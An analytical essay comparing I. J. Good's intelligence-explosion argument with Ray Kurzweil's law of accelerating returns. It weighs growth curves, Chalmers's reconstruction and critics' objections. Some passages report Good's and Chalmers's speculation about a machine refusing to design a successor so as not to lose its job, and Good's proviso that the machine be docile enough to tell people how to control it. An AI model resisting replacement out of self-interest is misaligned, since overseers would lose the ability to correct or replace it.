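# Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and Good's intelligence explosion compared

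## Two arguments for runaway machine intelligence and the terms they use

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and technology begins to change faster than people can follow. People use two quite different arguments to support the claim that it will happen. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil extends the curve of past technical progress into the future and predicts that the singularity will arrive in about 2045. The British statistician I. J. Good argued that if a machine cleverer than any person existed, it could design machines better than itself, and people would fall far behind.

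Good gave the best-known version of his argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected an "intelligence explosion" once such machines began designing their successors. This would create a self-improvement loop in which each generation of machines designs the next. Good guessed at dates for the first ultraintelligent machine, including 1978, but his argument does not depend on when it arrives.

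Kurzweil argues from history. His law of accelerating returns holds that evolutionary processes, in which he includes technology, speed up exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he traces this acceleration back to the origin of life and treats human-level AI as a continuation of it.

### Good, Kurzweil and their texts

Good (1916–2009), born Isadore Jacob Gudak, studied at Jesus College, Cambridge, according to organism.earth's *Irving John Good*. Nick Bostrom writes in a passage of *Superintelligence* on Bookmate that Good was chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War. By the late 1950s Good was working for the Royal Naval Scientific Service, and by 1965 he held positions at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Stanley Kubrick consulted him on computing and artificial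 intelligence for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

Kurzweil's forecasting grew out of his work as an inventor. According to the biographical note to his article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, he led the teams that built an early machine for reading print aloud, the first character-recognition system for any typeface and the first commercial large-vocabulary speech recognizer. He recalls concluding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, and seldom because the engineers cannot get them to work. An inventor has to design for the components and markets that will exist when the product is ready. Kurzweil therefore began to model how fast electronics, memory and communications were improving, and in the 1980s he used the same models to forecast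 the decades ahead.

Both men returned to their arguments several times:

- 1959: Good, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. This IBM research report grew out of a lecture that Good gave in December 1958. Most of it concerns artificial neurons; the word "explosion" comes on the last page of the text.
- 1962: Good, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. A short essay in the collection *The Scientist Speculates*, with the guess of 1978.
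- 1965: Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He drew it from talks of 1962 and 1963 and finished the text in May 1964. The intelligence explosion takes up a few paragraphs near the start of a long paper on memory, meaning and neural circuitry.
- 1999: Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. A popular book that opens with the acceleration of technology and then imagines life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.
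- 2001: Kurzweil, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. The essay sets out the law point by point, with a simple mathematical model.
- 2005: Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, the fullest statement of the case.
- 2024: Kurzweil, *The Singularity is Nearer*. Here he extends his chart of computing costs to 2023 and keeps to 2045.

### Three shapes of growth

"Exponential" has a narrower meaning in mathematics than in ordinary talk, where it just means very fast. The differences between exponential growth and two related kinds matter here because only one of the three reaches infinity in a finite time.

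Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Something that doubles every year goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Kurzweil illustrates it with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through the board the inventor has about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field. By the last square he has 18 million trillion, which would take rice fields covering twice the surface of the Earth. The total is still finite, as it would be on a board of any size.

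In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. It ends those years at 2, 8, 128 and 32,768. After ten years it has 308 digits, but it is still finite, as it will be after any number of years. Kurzweil finds this pattern in the history of computing. By his count, the computing speed a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

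Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in a finite time, at least mathematically. If a quantity starts at 1, first doubles in 12 months, and then takes half as long for each new doubling, it reaches 2 at month 12, 4 at month 18, 8 at month 21 and 16 at month 22.5. All later doublings also happen before month 24, because 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on never adds up to more than 24. At month 24 the formula gives infinity. No real quantity can become infinite, so the formula must have stopped describing the thing it was modeling by then.

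Double exponential and hyperbolic growth are easy to confuse because doubling times shrink in both. In the double exponential example, the doubling time halves once per calendar year, regardless of how much the quantity has grown, and only a finite number of doublings can occur by any given date. In the hyperbolic example, the doubling time halves with every doubling, so growth itself speeds up later growth.

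Neither Kurzweil nor Good predicts anything infinite. Kurzweil's curves are exponential or double exponential, and he writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that "the growth rates remain finite, although extraordinarily large", a point he repeats in 2024. Good drew no curve. In a note to his 1962 essay, he explains that by an "explosive" development in science he meant one "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which describes its speed but not the shape of its growth.

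### From a curve to a date

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by continuing a measured curve into the future. Kurzweil gives the early Internet as an example. During the 1980s it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years without the public noticing. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes, also in two years, and everybody noticed. The number of nodes doubled every year in both periods, so anyone who had plotted the early numbers and extended the curve could have predicted the later ones. Kurzweil thinks people mostly extend a straight line instead because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight to anyone living through it.

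The most famous trend of this kind is Moore's law. In the mid-1970s Gordon Moore, then chairman of the chip maker Intel, observed that engineers could fit twice as many transistors (the tiny electronic switches that make up chips) on an integrated circuit every 24 months. Kurzweil adds that a denser circuit can run twice as fast because electrons have less distance to travel. He concludes that computing power quadruples every two years, or doubles every year.

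Moore's law can only describe machines that have chips. Kurzweil prefers to track price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, usually $1,000 adjusted for inflation. This measure reflects improvements in the design of the whole computer, such as working on several instructions in parallel, which a count of transistors does not. It also applies just as well to mechanical calculators, so the record can go back to the machines that tabulated the 1890 United States census.

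Kurzweil divides that longer record into five paradigms. He uses "paradigm" to mean a technical method that improves until it reaches its limits and another replaces it. The vacuum tube was one, and the integrated circuit is the fifth. Improvement within a paradigm follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then rapid, then flat. Kurzweil expected chips to reach the flat part by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace them. In his view, the end of Moore's law would not end the overall growth in computing power, because Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm.

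### What "singularity" means

Mathematicians call a point a singularity when a function has no proper value there. The standard example is 1/x at x = 0, because 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero. If x is the time left until some date, this is hyperbolic growth. Physicists use the same word for the center of a black hole, where the density of matter becomes infinite in theory and the known laws of physics fail. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the technological term to the mathematical one and takes the rate of progress as the function that breaks down. This fairly describes the word's origin but not Kurzweil's forecast, in which the function never breaks down. Kurzweil calls the word a metaphor and says he chose it because people cannot comprehend such a radical change at their present level of intelligence.

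The use of "singularity" to describe human history is older than either argument. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote of a "technological singularity" in *Omni* magazine in 1983 and developed the idea in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge argued that the arrival of minds greater than human ones would cause the singularity, and he stressed that people cannot predict what such minds would do.

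Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period, not a single event, in which technology changes so fast and with such deep effects that it transforms human life irreversibly. He grants that it is hard to see past this "event horizon", a term for the boundary around a black hole from which no light returns, but he thinks people can still make meaningful predictions about life beyond it. For instance, he expects people to merge with their machines and still consider the resulting civilization human.

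"Singularity" can mean a period of very rapid change, a runaway process among machines, or the limit of what anyone can foresee. Good's term was "intelligence explosion", which many later writers also call a singularity. Using one name for both would assume that the two arguments are about the same thing. It is safer to use "singularity" for the period Kurzweil forecasts and "intelligence explosion" for what Good said would follow when ultraintelligent machines design still better ones.

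The two arguments can also be compared by their "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Writers on AI call a takeoff hard if it is fast and soft if it is slow. Kurzweil predicts human-level machines in 2029 and the singularity sixteen years later. In his 1959 report, Good thought that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a critical size. If so, he wrote, there would be "only a very short transition period" before excellent machines became plentiful.

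## Good's case from machines that design better machines

Good's argument of 1965 takes up two sentences. Written out in steps, including one that he leaves unstated, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
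4. Those machines could design machines better than themselves, and so on down the line.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Step 1 is a definition, and step 2 is hard to dispute. Step 3 follows from them, because a machine that people could out-design would not count as ultraintelligent. Whether anyone can build an ultraintelligent machine is an empirical question, and Good argues separately that it can be done.

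Step 4 is also empirical, and the explosion depends on it. Good's definition compares the machine only with people, so a machine could design far better than any engineer and still never produce anything better than itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good only implies that the design step can be repeated.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills in Good's reasoning in *The Singularity*. Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than they are. It is also a better designer, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since it is itself a machine that people designed, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

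Good's argument works if a better designer can always reach a higher level of intelligence. But a designer can also be better because it works faster or makes fewer mistakes, while still reaching the same result. For example, a fast crossword solver finishes sooner than a slow one but fills in the same grid.

### The versions of 1959 and 1962

Good had held the idea for years. In 1965 he referred readers to three of his earlier pieces, the oldest a 1951 review of a book by D. R. Hartree.

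In the 1959 IBM report, Good starts with a "good enough" machine, costing perhaps $100 million, and has it design a better one. He predicts that an "explosion" will then "clearly occur", and that people will hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work. He thinks this could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem. The important thing, he writes, is to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

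The 1959 machine only has to be good enough at design, not better than people at everything, and engineers might meet that condition sooner. But the definition no longer guarantees that the machine can out-design people, so somebody has to show that it can.

Good also thought research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the short transition he expected and give people a chance to adapt.

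In his 1962 essay, Good bases his case for an intelligence explosion on an analogy with evolution. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, he reasons, but spent only a million of them on human forms, so most of the work must lie in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The analogy is the weak point, because Good assumes that what took evolution little time will cost engineers little money, and he gives no other reason to believe it.

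A machine that could design its replacement might refuse to do so. Good noticed this in 1962 and suggested that people could let a selfish machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. In 1965 he mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and he answered that such a machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. But a machine that objects to being replaced may also object to becoming unrecognizable.

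Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling, but he also considered the possibility that it does. In that case, machines would be extremely useful for retrieving information and translating languages, but their music and poetry would mostly seem uninspired. Any explosion in the sciences and arts would have to come mainly from specially bred men and women of genius.

A note to the essay suggests that intelligence might have a ceiling because a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organize, just as a business or a country can be too large. This would explain why people are not more intelligent than they are. Good preferred other explanations, for instance that a larger head would make people top-heavy.

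An editor of the collection also cautioned, in brackets, that some problems may be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor was thinking of psychical research, but this doubt matters more if designing better machines is such a problem.

### What Good expected of the first machine

In the 1965 paper, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network. He estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, which work in parallel to a degree that no computer of the time approached. Electronic parts might be a million times faster than neurons, but he still thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel".

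Good suggested that tiny short-range radios might connect the machine's artificial neurons. Two neurons would be linked if their radios used the same or nearby frequencies, and more accurate tuning would strengthen the link. The machine would learn much as a child does, through positive and negative reinforcement. It would need to handle ordinary language well so that its instructor could teach it quickly. Today's leading AI systems don't use such radios, but they are very large neural networks that run in parallel.

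Good discussed cost in reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

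Good guessed that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. To weigh this against the benefit, he used an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might instead do that much harm.

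Good's dates also concern the first machine. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to build, give or take a factor of 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years. By 1965 he thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He never estimated how long each machine would take to design the next.

### The docility proviso

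Good's most famous claim is that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In Good's argument, machines go on designing better machines whether or not they are docile, but people can safely stop inventing only if the machine is docile. Otherwise, they still need to invent at least a way to control it. Good also seems to assume that people will not know how to control the machine when they build it, since he relies on the machine to tell them.

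Good is both hopeful and uneasy in the paper. He opens by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Soon afterwards he raises the possibility that the human race will become redundant, and he asks whether a machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle an obsolete one. He says these matters seem to him "very real and urgent".

Readers can easily miss the proviso. Good leaves it out when he repeats the "last invention" claim in his conclusions. Chalmers ends his quotation of the passage just before it, and Kurzweil also shortens his quotation of Good.

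### What the argument leaves out

Good gives no data on how quickly machines improve at designing machines, and in 1965 there was hardly anything to measure. He also gives no law of growth. His premises imply that each machine is better than the last, but not how much better or how long each one takes to appear.

Gains that satisfy step 4 may or may not look like an explosion, depending on their size. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent after 49 generations, which does look like an explosion. If the first gain is 10 percent and each later gain is half the previous one, the series still satisfies step 4, but the machines never get more than about 21 percent above where they started, however many generations they go through.

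The premises don't imply a date either. The lack of an ultraintelligent machine by 1978, or by the end of the century, doesn't weaken the argument, but nobody can use the argument alone to forecast when anything will happen.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers set out to make the argument precise enough that a skeptic would have to name the premise they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

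1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and he adds "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument. He supports the first premise by arguing that engineers will eventually be able to emulate a brain, and that they should be able to match what evolution achieved without foresight.

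Good's definition starts with a machine already far above human level, whereas Chalmers's second premise requires him to explain how people would get past that level. He argues that they will probably create AI by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Having children can create human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is not more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, since people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm after it first works.

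Good's reasoning supports the third premise. Chalmers uses δ for the margin by which the first AI+ surpasses its creator. Each later machine must surpass its creator by at least δ, so the gains cannot shrink toward zero. Most of this part of the argument is definition and logic. The substantive assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that when intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. This only has to hold for one kind of machine, over as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

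Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. Chalmers therefore gives a second version of the argument that relies on a narrower ability, such as programming. If better programmers can create systems that are better still at programming, and by a proportional amount, programming ability can explode. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) describes this as a clever way to avoid defining intelligence. It leaves open how much else would improve along with programming. Chalmers accepts that the ability to make peace, for example, might not improve.

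A defeater is anything that keeps a system from using an ability it has, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources, deliberate prevention or unwillingness. Good's selfish machine is an example, and Chalmers thinks that motives are the most likely thing to prevent an explosion. People might decide against building AI+, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor is not in its interest. If a machine lacks the ability to design a better one, the proportionality thesis is false, and no defeater is involved because there is no ability to block.

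### Whether better designers keep getting better

The thesis could be false because of diminishing returns. Chalmers gives the example of gains in intelligence that shrink from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, and he calls this problem perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind. He replies that a 10 percent gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that produce a gain of more than 10 percent in the next generation. He says Alan Turing's design ability was only a little greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

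Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two objections to this example. First, it is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show that large gains will continue through many rounds of self-improvement. Second, it equates intelligence with design ability, but many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right. Chalmers's argument requires returns to stay large, and the Turing example makes it plausible only that they can be large at some point.

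Thorstad also has evidence that returns usually fall. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. People catch the easy fish first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, the same amount yielded less than one. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers, so machines would face it too.

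This objection is serious but not decisive. The drug figures show how the return on a fixed amount of research changes, but in a self-improvement loop the amount grows, because each better machine is also a better researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore treats diminishing returns as an obstacle that an explosion has to overcome, and whether it does depends on numbers Good never had. Thorstad allows that falling returns may matter little for modest advances, but he doubts that growth would continue over many orders of magnitude.

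Chalmers answers 26 commentaries on his paper in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replies that his definitions rule out such a series, because every gain must be at least δ. This is correct, but the definitions don't guarantee that a machine meeting them will ever exist. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument for AI++, and he regrets that none of the commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he thinks the whole case may largely depend on.

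His fallback argument is that even if intelligence stopped improving soon after passing the human level, speed might still give machines much of the power of superintelligence. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, did in five years. It would be hard to say how such a being fell short of superintelligence.

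A more radical objection is that no machine can design one more intelligent than itself. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) reaches this result for idealized machines whose intelligence is measured by ordinals, numbers that extend the counting numbers past infinity. A machine that designs another, the argument goes, presumably knows the other's code and knows that the other is mathematically truthful. On this measure, that knowledge makes the designer the more intelligent of the two. Each generation would then rank below the last, and the process would eventually stop because a descending sequence of ordinals is always finite.

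The paper acknowledges that the proof has a large loophole, because two machines that collaborate might each know only part of their successor's code. The assumption about truthfulness is also doubtful for systems that people train instead of writing line by line, since the trainers seldom know that everything the system concludes is true. In his reply, Chalmers makes the related argument that machine learning and artificial evolution can produce intelligence without their users fully understanding it.

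Experiments could help, but a short run of successes would not be enough. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that a system that gets better at improving itself over a few generations will not necessarily keep accelerating. A larger gain in one generation need not make the next generation arrive sooner.

A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley suggested a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is a teacher who surpasses all existing teachers at every teaching activity. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". The steps match Good's almost word for word, yet hardly anyone would expect such an explosion. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain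 may limit what any teacher can achieve. Machines might escape that limit because engineers can give them more memory or a new design, which no teacher can do for a pupil, but this reason comes from facts about machines rather than from Good's definition.

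## Kurzweil's case from a century of accelerating technology

Good's argument depends on facts about machines that do not follow from his definitions. Kurzweil starts with data he collected on the speeds and prices of calculating machines since the nineteenth century and the dates of important events since the origin of life. He concluded that a single law explains the acceleration in both records.

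### The parts of the law

Kurzweil presents the law of accelerating returns as a list of claims. Four of them do most of the work:

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper. By about 2002, as Kurzweil explained in a talk for Edge, an online magazine, they set the high-level parameters of a new computer and software worked out twelve levels of intermediate design.
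2. The returns grow exponentially. "Returns" here means the speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power of what the process produces.
3. Success attracts resources, which adds a second level of exponential growth. The computer industry of the 1940s consisted of a handful of projects. By 2005, Kurzweil notes, its revenue exceeded a trillion dollars a year, and research budgets had grown with it.
4. When one paradigm reaches its limits, another replaces it. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then transistors already had a market in portable radios.

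Better tools speed up the next round of design, but that alone does not make growth exponential. If each new problem is also harder than the last, better tools may only keep progress steady. Kurzweil addresses this in *Kurzweil's Law* (2004) by arguing that "innovation is multiplicative, not additive." Engineers, for example, try to double a chip's speed rather than add a fixed amount to it. Growth is then exponential as long as such improvements come at a steady pace. Whether they do is a historical question, and the equations in his 2001 essay assume an answer.

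Kurzweil estimates that the price-performance of information technology doubles about every year, but that the paradigm-shift rate, his term for the pace at which new technical approaches appear and spread, doubles only about every ten years. He bases his forecast for 2045 on the yearly doubling and his claim about 20,000 years of progress on the ten-year doubling.

### What changed between versions

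In 1999, Kurzweil presented the law of accelerating returns as half of a larger law. He proposed in "The Law of Time and Chaos", the first chapter of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, that the time between important events grows longer as chaos increases and shorter as order increases. He used the physical universe as his example of slowing down, since most of its important events came just after the Big Bang, and life and technology as his examples of speeding up. In the 2001 essay he left out the slowing down and presented the law as a description of evolutionary processes.

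In 2004 Kurzweil added the S-curve of each paradigm to the list. He also defined "order" as information that fits a purpose. A file of radiation readings from space contains information, but doubling its length does not make it more orderly in this sense. A new theory that replaces several old ones can increase order while reducing the amount of information.

This definition makes the law hard to test, because Kurzweil holds that order grows exponentially but gives no unit for measuring it. His evidence therefore concerns other things, mainly how much computing a dollar buys and how much time passes between important events.

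Kurzweil changed his numbers less than his wording. In 2001 he estimated that the progress of the whole twentieth century equaled about 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and in 2004 and 2005 he lowered this to 20 years. His predicted date for a $1,000 computer that matches a human brain in raw capacity stayed between 2019 and 2023.

### Forty-nine machines

The best evidence for the law is a chart for which Kurzweil calculated the price-performance of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They include a relay machine that British codebreakers used in the Second World War, the vacuum-tube computer that predicted Eisenhower's election on CBS, and the personal computer on which Kurzweil dictated his essay.

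Kurzweil plots the results on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply the quantity by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. The line for the machines bends upward, and his doubling times of three years, then two, then one come from this bend. The smooth curve he fits to the chart gives doubling times of about four years in 1900, a little over two in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. On that curve, the growth rate itself does increase, but slowly, doubling about every 57 years.

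Kurzweil turns the curve into a forecast by estimating the brain's capacity. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 buys that capacity in about 2023 and the capacity of ten billion brains in about 2049. Both dates assume that neural-network calculations are at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, which he estimates brings the dates forward by about six years.

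Kurzweil's forecast is not very sensitive to his estimate of the brain's computing power. If computing power doubles every year and the estimate is ten times too low, the date moves later by a little over three years. This is a strength of reasoning from exponential trends, though it holds only while the trend continues.

Kurzweil chose the machines himself, and machines often become famous because they were ahead of their time. This selection could hardly have produced the trend, because his fitted curve rises by a factor of more than 100 trillion over the century, far more than the difference between a good machine and an average one of the same year. Selection could more easily have affected the bend, which depends on much smaller differences.

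The Human Genome Project is a good example of how this kind of reasoning can predict progress. Kurzweil says that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and that many thought the whole genome would take a century. If output doubles every year, a project that completes one ten-thousandth of the work in its first year finishes in its fourteenth. The Human Genome Project finished within its planned fifteen years, and most of the work came near the end.

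### Milestones from fifteen lists

Kurzweil's data on computers cover only a century, so for the longer record he uses a graph of important events. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points run from the origin of life, which came two billion years before the first complex cells, to the personal computer, which came fourteen years before the World Wide Web. They fall close to a straight line.

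To answer the objection that he picked events that fit, Kurzweil presents a second graph, which combines fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists disagree about dates, which makes the line thicker, but the points still fall along a line. The physicist Theodore Modis, who supplied two of the fifteen lists, merged similar events into 28 "canonical milestones", which show the same pattern.

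The reply deals with Kurzweil's personal taste, but not with a bias that all the lists may share. People know more about recent events and divide them more finely. Suppose someone lists one event from 10 billion years ago, one from a billion, one from 100 million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is then nine-tenths of the time since the earlier event, and the points form a straight line solely because the list includes one event for every factor of ten.

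The axes make such a line likely. If the next event has already happened, the time between the two events cannot be longer than the time since the earlier one, so no point can lie above the diagonal. A point can lie far below the diagonal only if two ancient events happened close together, and people who make lists tend to merge such events. Kurzweil's graph shows the Cambrian explosion, in which animal body plans developed over tens of millions of years, as a single point, but it gives the computer and the personal computer separate points.

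The line also shows hyperbolic rather than exponential growth. Complex cells appeared about halfway between the origin of life and today, and the Web appeared about halfway between the personal computer and Kurzweil's book. If each gap takes up half the time left before the present, the gaps shrink to zero there, which puts the hyperbola's infinite point at the date the graph was drawn. A person who graphed a similar list in 1905 would have found the infinite point in 1905.

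The writer Kevin Kelly critiqued the book in *The Singularity Is Always Near*. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil answers that "singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole rather than a point of infinity. Densities at the horizon, he says, are large but finite. This clarifies the word but gives no reason to trust the trend line.

Some acceleration over the history of life is surely real, since single-celled organisms were the only life on Earth for billions of years and industry has transformed the planet in about two centuries. But the graphs cannot measure how fast the acceleration is. A fairer test would need a rule for choosing events that was fixed in advance and did not depend on their dates.

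### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil says the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2000. The figure follows from a paradigm-shift rate that doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the first is worth 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460 years over the century.

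Two of Kurzweil's other figures fit the same method. For the twentieth century, it gives 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ...), or 20 years. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that a hundred years of progress would take only 25 calendar years. Ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to exactly 100 years of progress.

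This method overstates progress because each decade reaches its final rate only at the end. The results change only modestly if the rate rises continuously. The twenty-first century then produces about 14,800 years of progress, and a hundred years of progress takes about 30 calendar years instead of 25.

The doubling time matters much more. If the rate doubled every 20 years instead of every ten, continuous growth would give only about 900 years of progress in the century. The ten-year estimate therefore has to be accurate, and one of Kurzweil's own examples counts against it. He writes that the telephone, invented in the late nineteenth century, took about half a century to come into wide use, and that the cell phone took a decade in the late twentieth. He also writes that adoption times halve every decade, but at that rate they would have fallen about a thousandfold in the century or so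 between these inventions, not fivefold.

Two inventions are a small sample, but they show how much the estimate of total progress depends on the assumption. If progress speeds up fivefold over the twenty-first century, the century contains about 250 years of progress. Kurzweil says that the rate "currently" doubles every decade, so he could reply that it accelerated more slowly in the past. But then the twentieth century contained more than 20 years of progress, and the contrast between the two centuries is smaller than he claims.

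### How the date comes out at 2045

The date of the singularity comes from a separate calculation about hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the argument from the 2005 book. In slightly condensed form, it goes:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world already spends more than $100 billion a year on computation, and by 2030 it will spend $1 trillion.
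3. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's spending in the early 2030s will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
4. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. Each year will therefore add as much capacity as the whole human race has.
5. This will not yet be the singularity, because it will not expand human intelligence profoundly enough.
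6. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A year's spending will then add a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and Kurzweil takes this to be profound enough.

The last step, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶, requires a great deal of acceleration. It takes about 30 doublings, which would have to average only about five months each to fit between 2032 and 2045. With a steady doubling every year, the same growth would last until about 2062. AI Impacts also gives a much higher upper figure for the early 2030s, from which each doubling would take about eight months. Either way, the 2045 date depends on the second level of growth, the part of the law that the data from the 49 machines support less strongly.

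Kurzweil's billionfold threshold is also arbitrary. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough, and suggests that the threshold makes more sense as an upper bound, by which point something disruptive should already have happened. If Kurzweil had chosen a thousandfold threshold, the same five-month doublings would have put the singularity in about 2036.

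AI Impacts also finds smaller gaps. Kurzweil compares the computing capacity that factories add in one year with the total capacity of human brains, when he should use the total capacity of all computers. The yearly addition and the total probably do not differ much if computers last only a few years. He also argues that machines will be better than brains because they are accurate and can always run at full capacity, but these advantages do not by themselves make machines better overall.

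Software is a more serious gap. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough and that somebody must also work out how to organize it. His main plan is to reverse engineer the brain. In 2005 he counted working models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he said the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. From this he expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and machines that could pass for human in conversation by 2029. But as AI Impacts observes, he never converts progress in understanding the brain into years so that it can be compared with progress in hardware. Although he shows that the software will improve quickly, he doesn't show that it will be ready by the dates he gives.

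### When exponential growth runs out

In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess argues that Kurzweil's reasoning soon becomes absurd. Kurzweil writes that the world will make 20 years of progress in 14 years, and then another 20 in 7. Bess keeps halving the time, and after 15 rounds, about 27 years from the start, all the change of the twentieth century fits into roughly eight hours.

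Bess treats Kurzweil's exponential growth as hyperbolic. Kurzweil's wording suggests this reading, but his assumption does not imply it. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive blocks of 20 years of progress at the starting rate take about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 calendar years. The times nearly halve at first and then shrink more and more slowly. After 27 years, the next block still takes almost three years.

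The correction does not affect his more general objection that every real exponential stops somewhere. He notes that a nuclear chain reaction also doubles repeatedly until it uses up its fuel or blows it apart. Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil used, similarly argues that growth in nature follows S-curves and that an apparent exponential is usually the early part of one.

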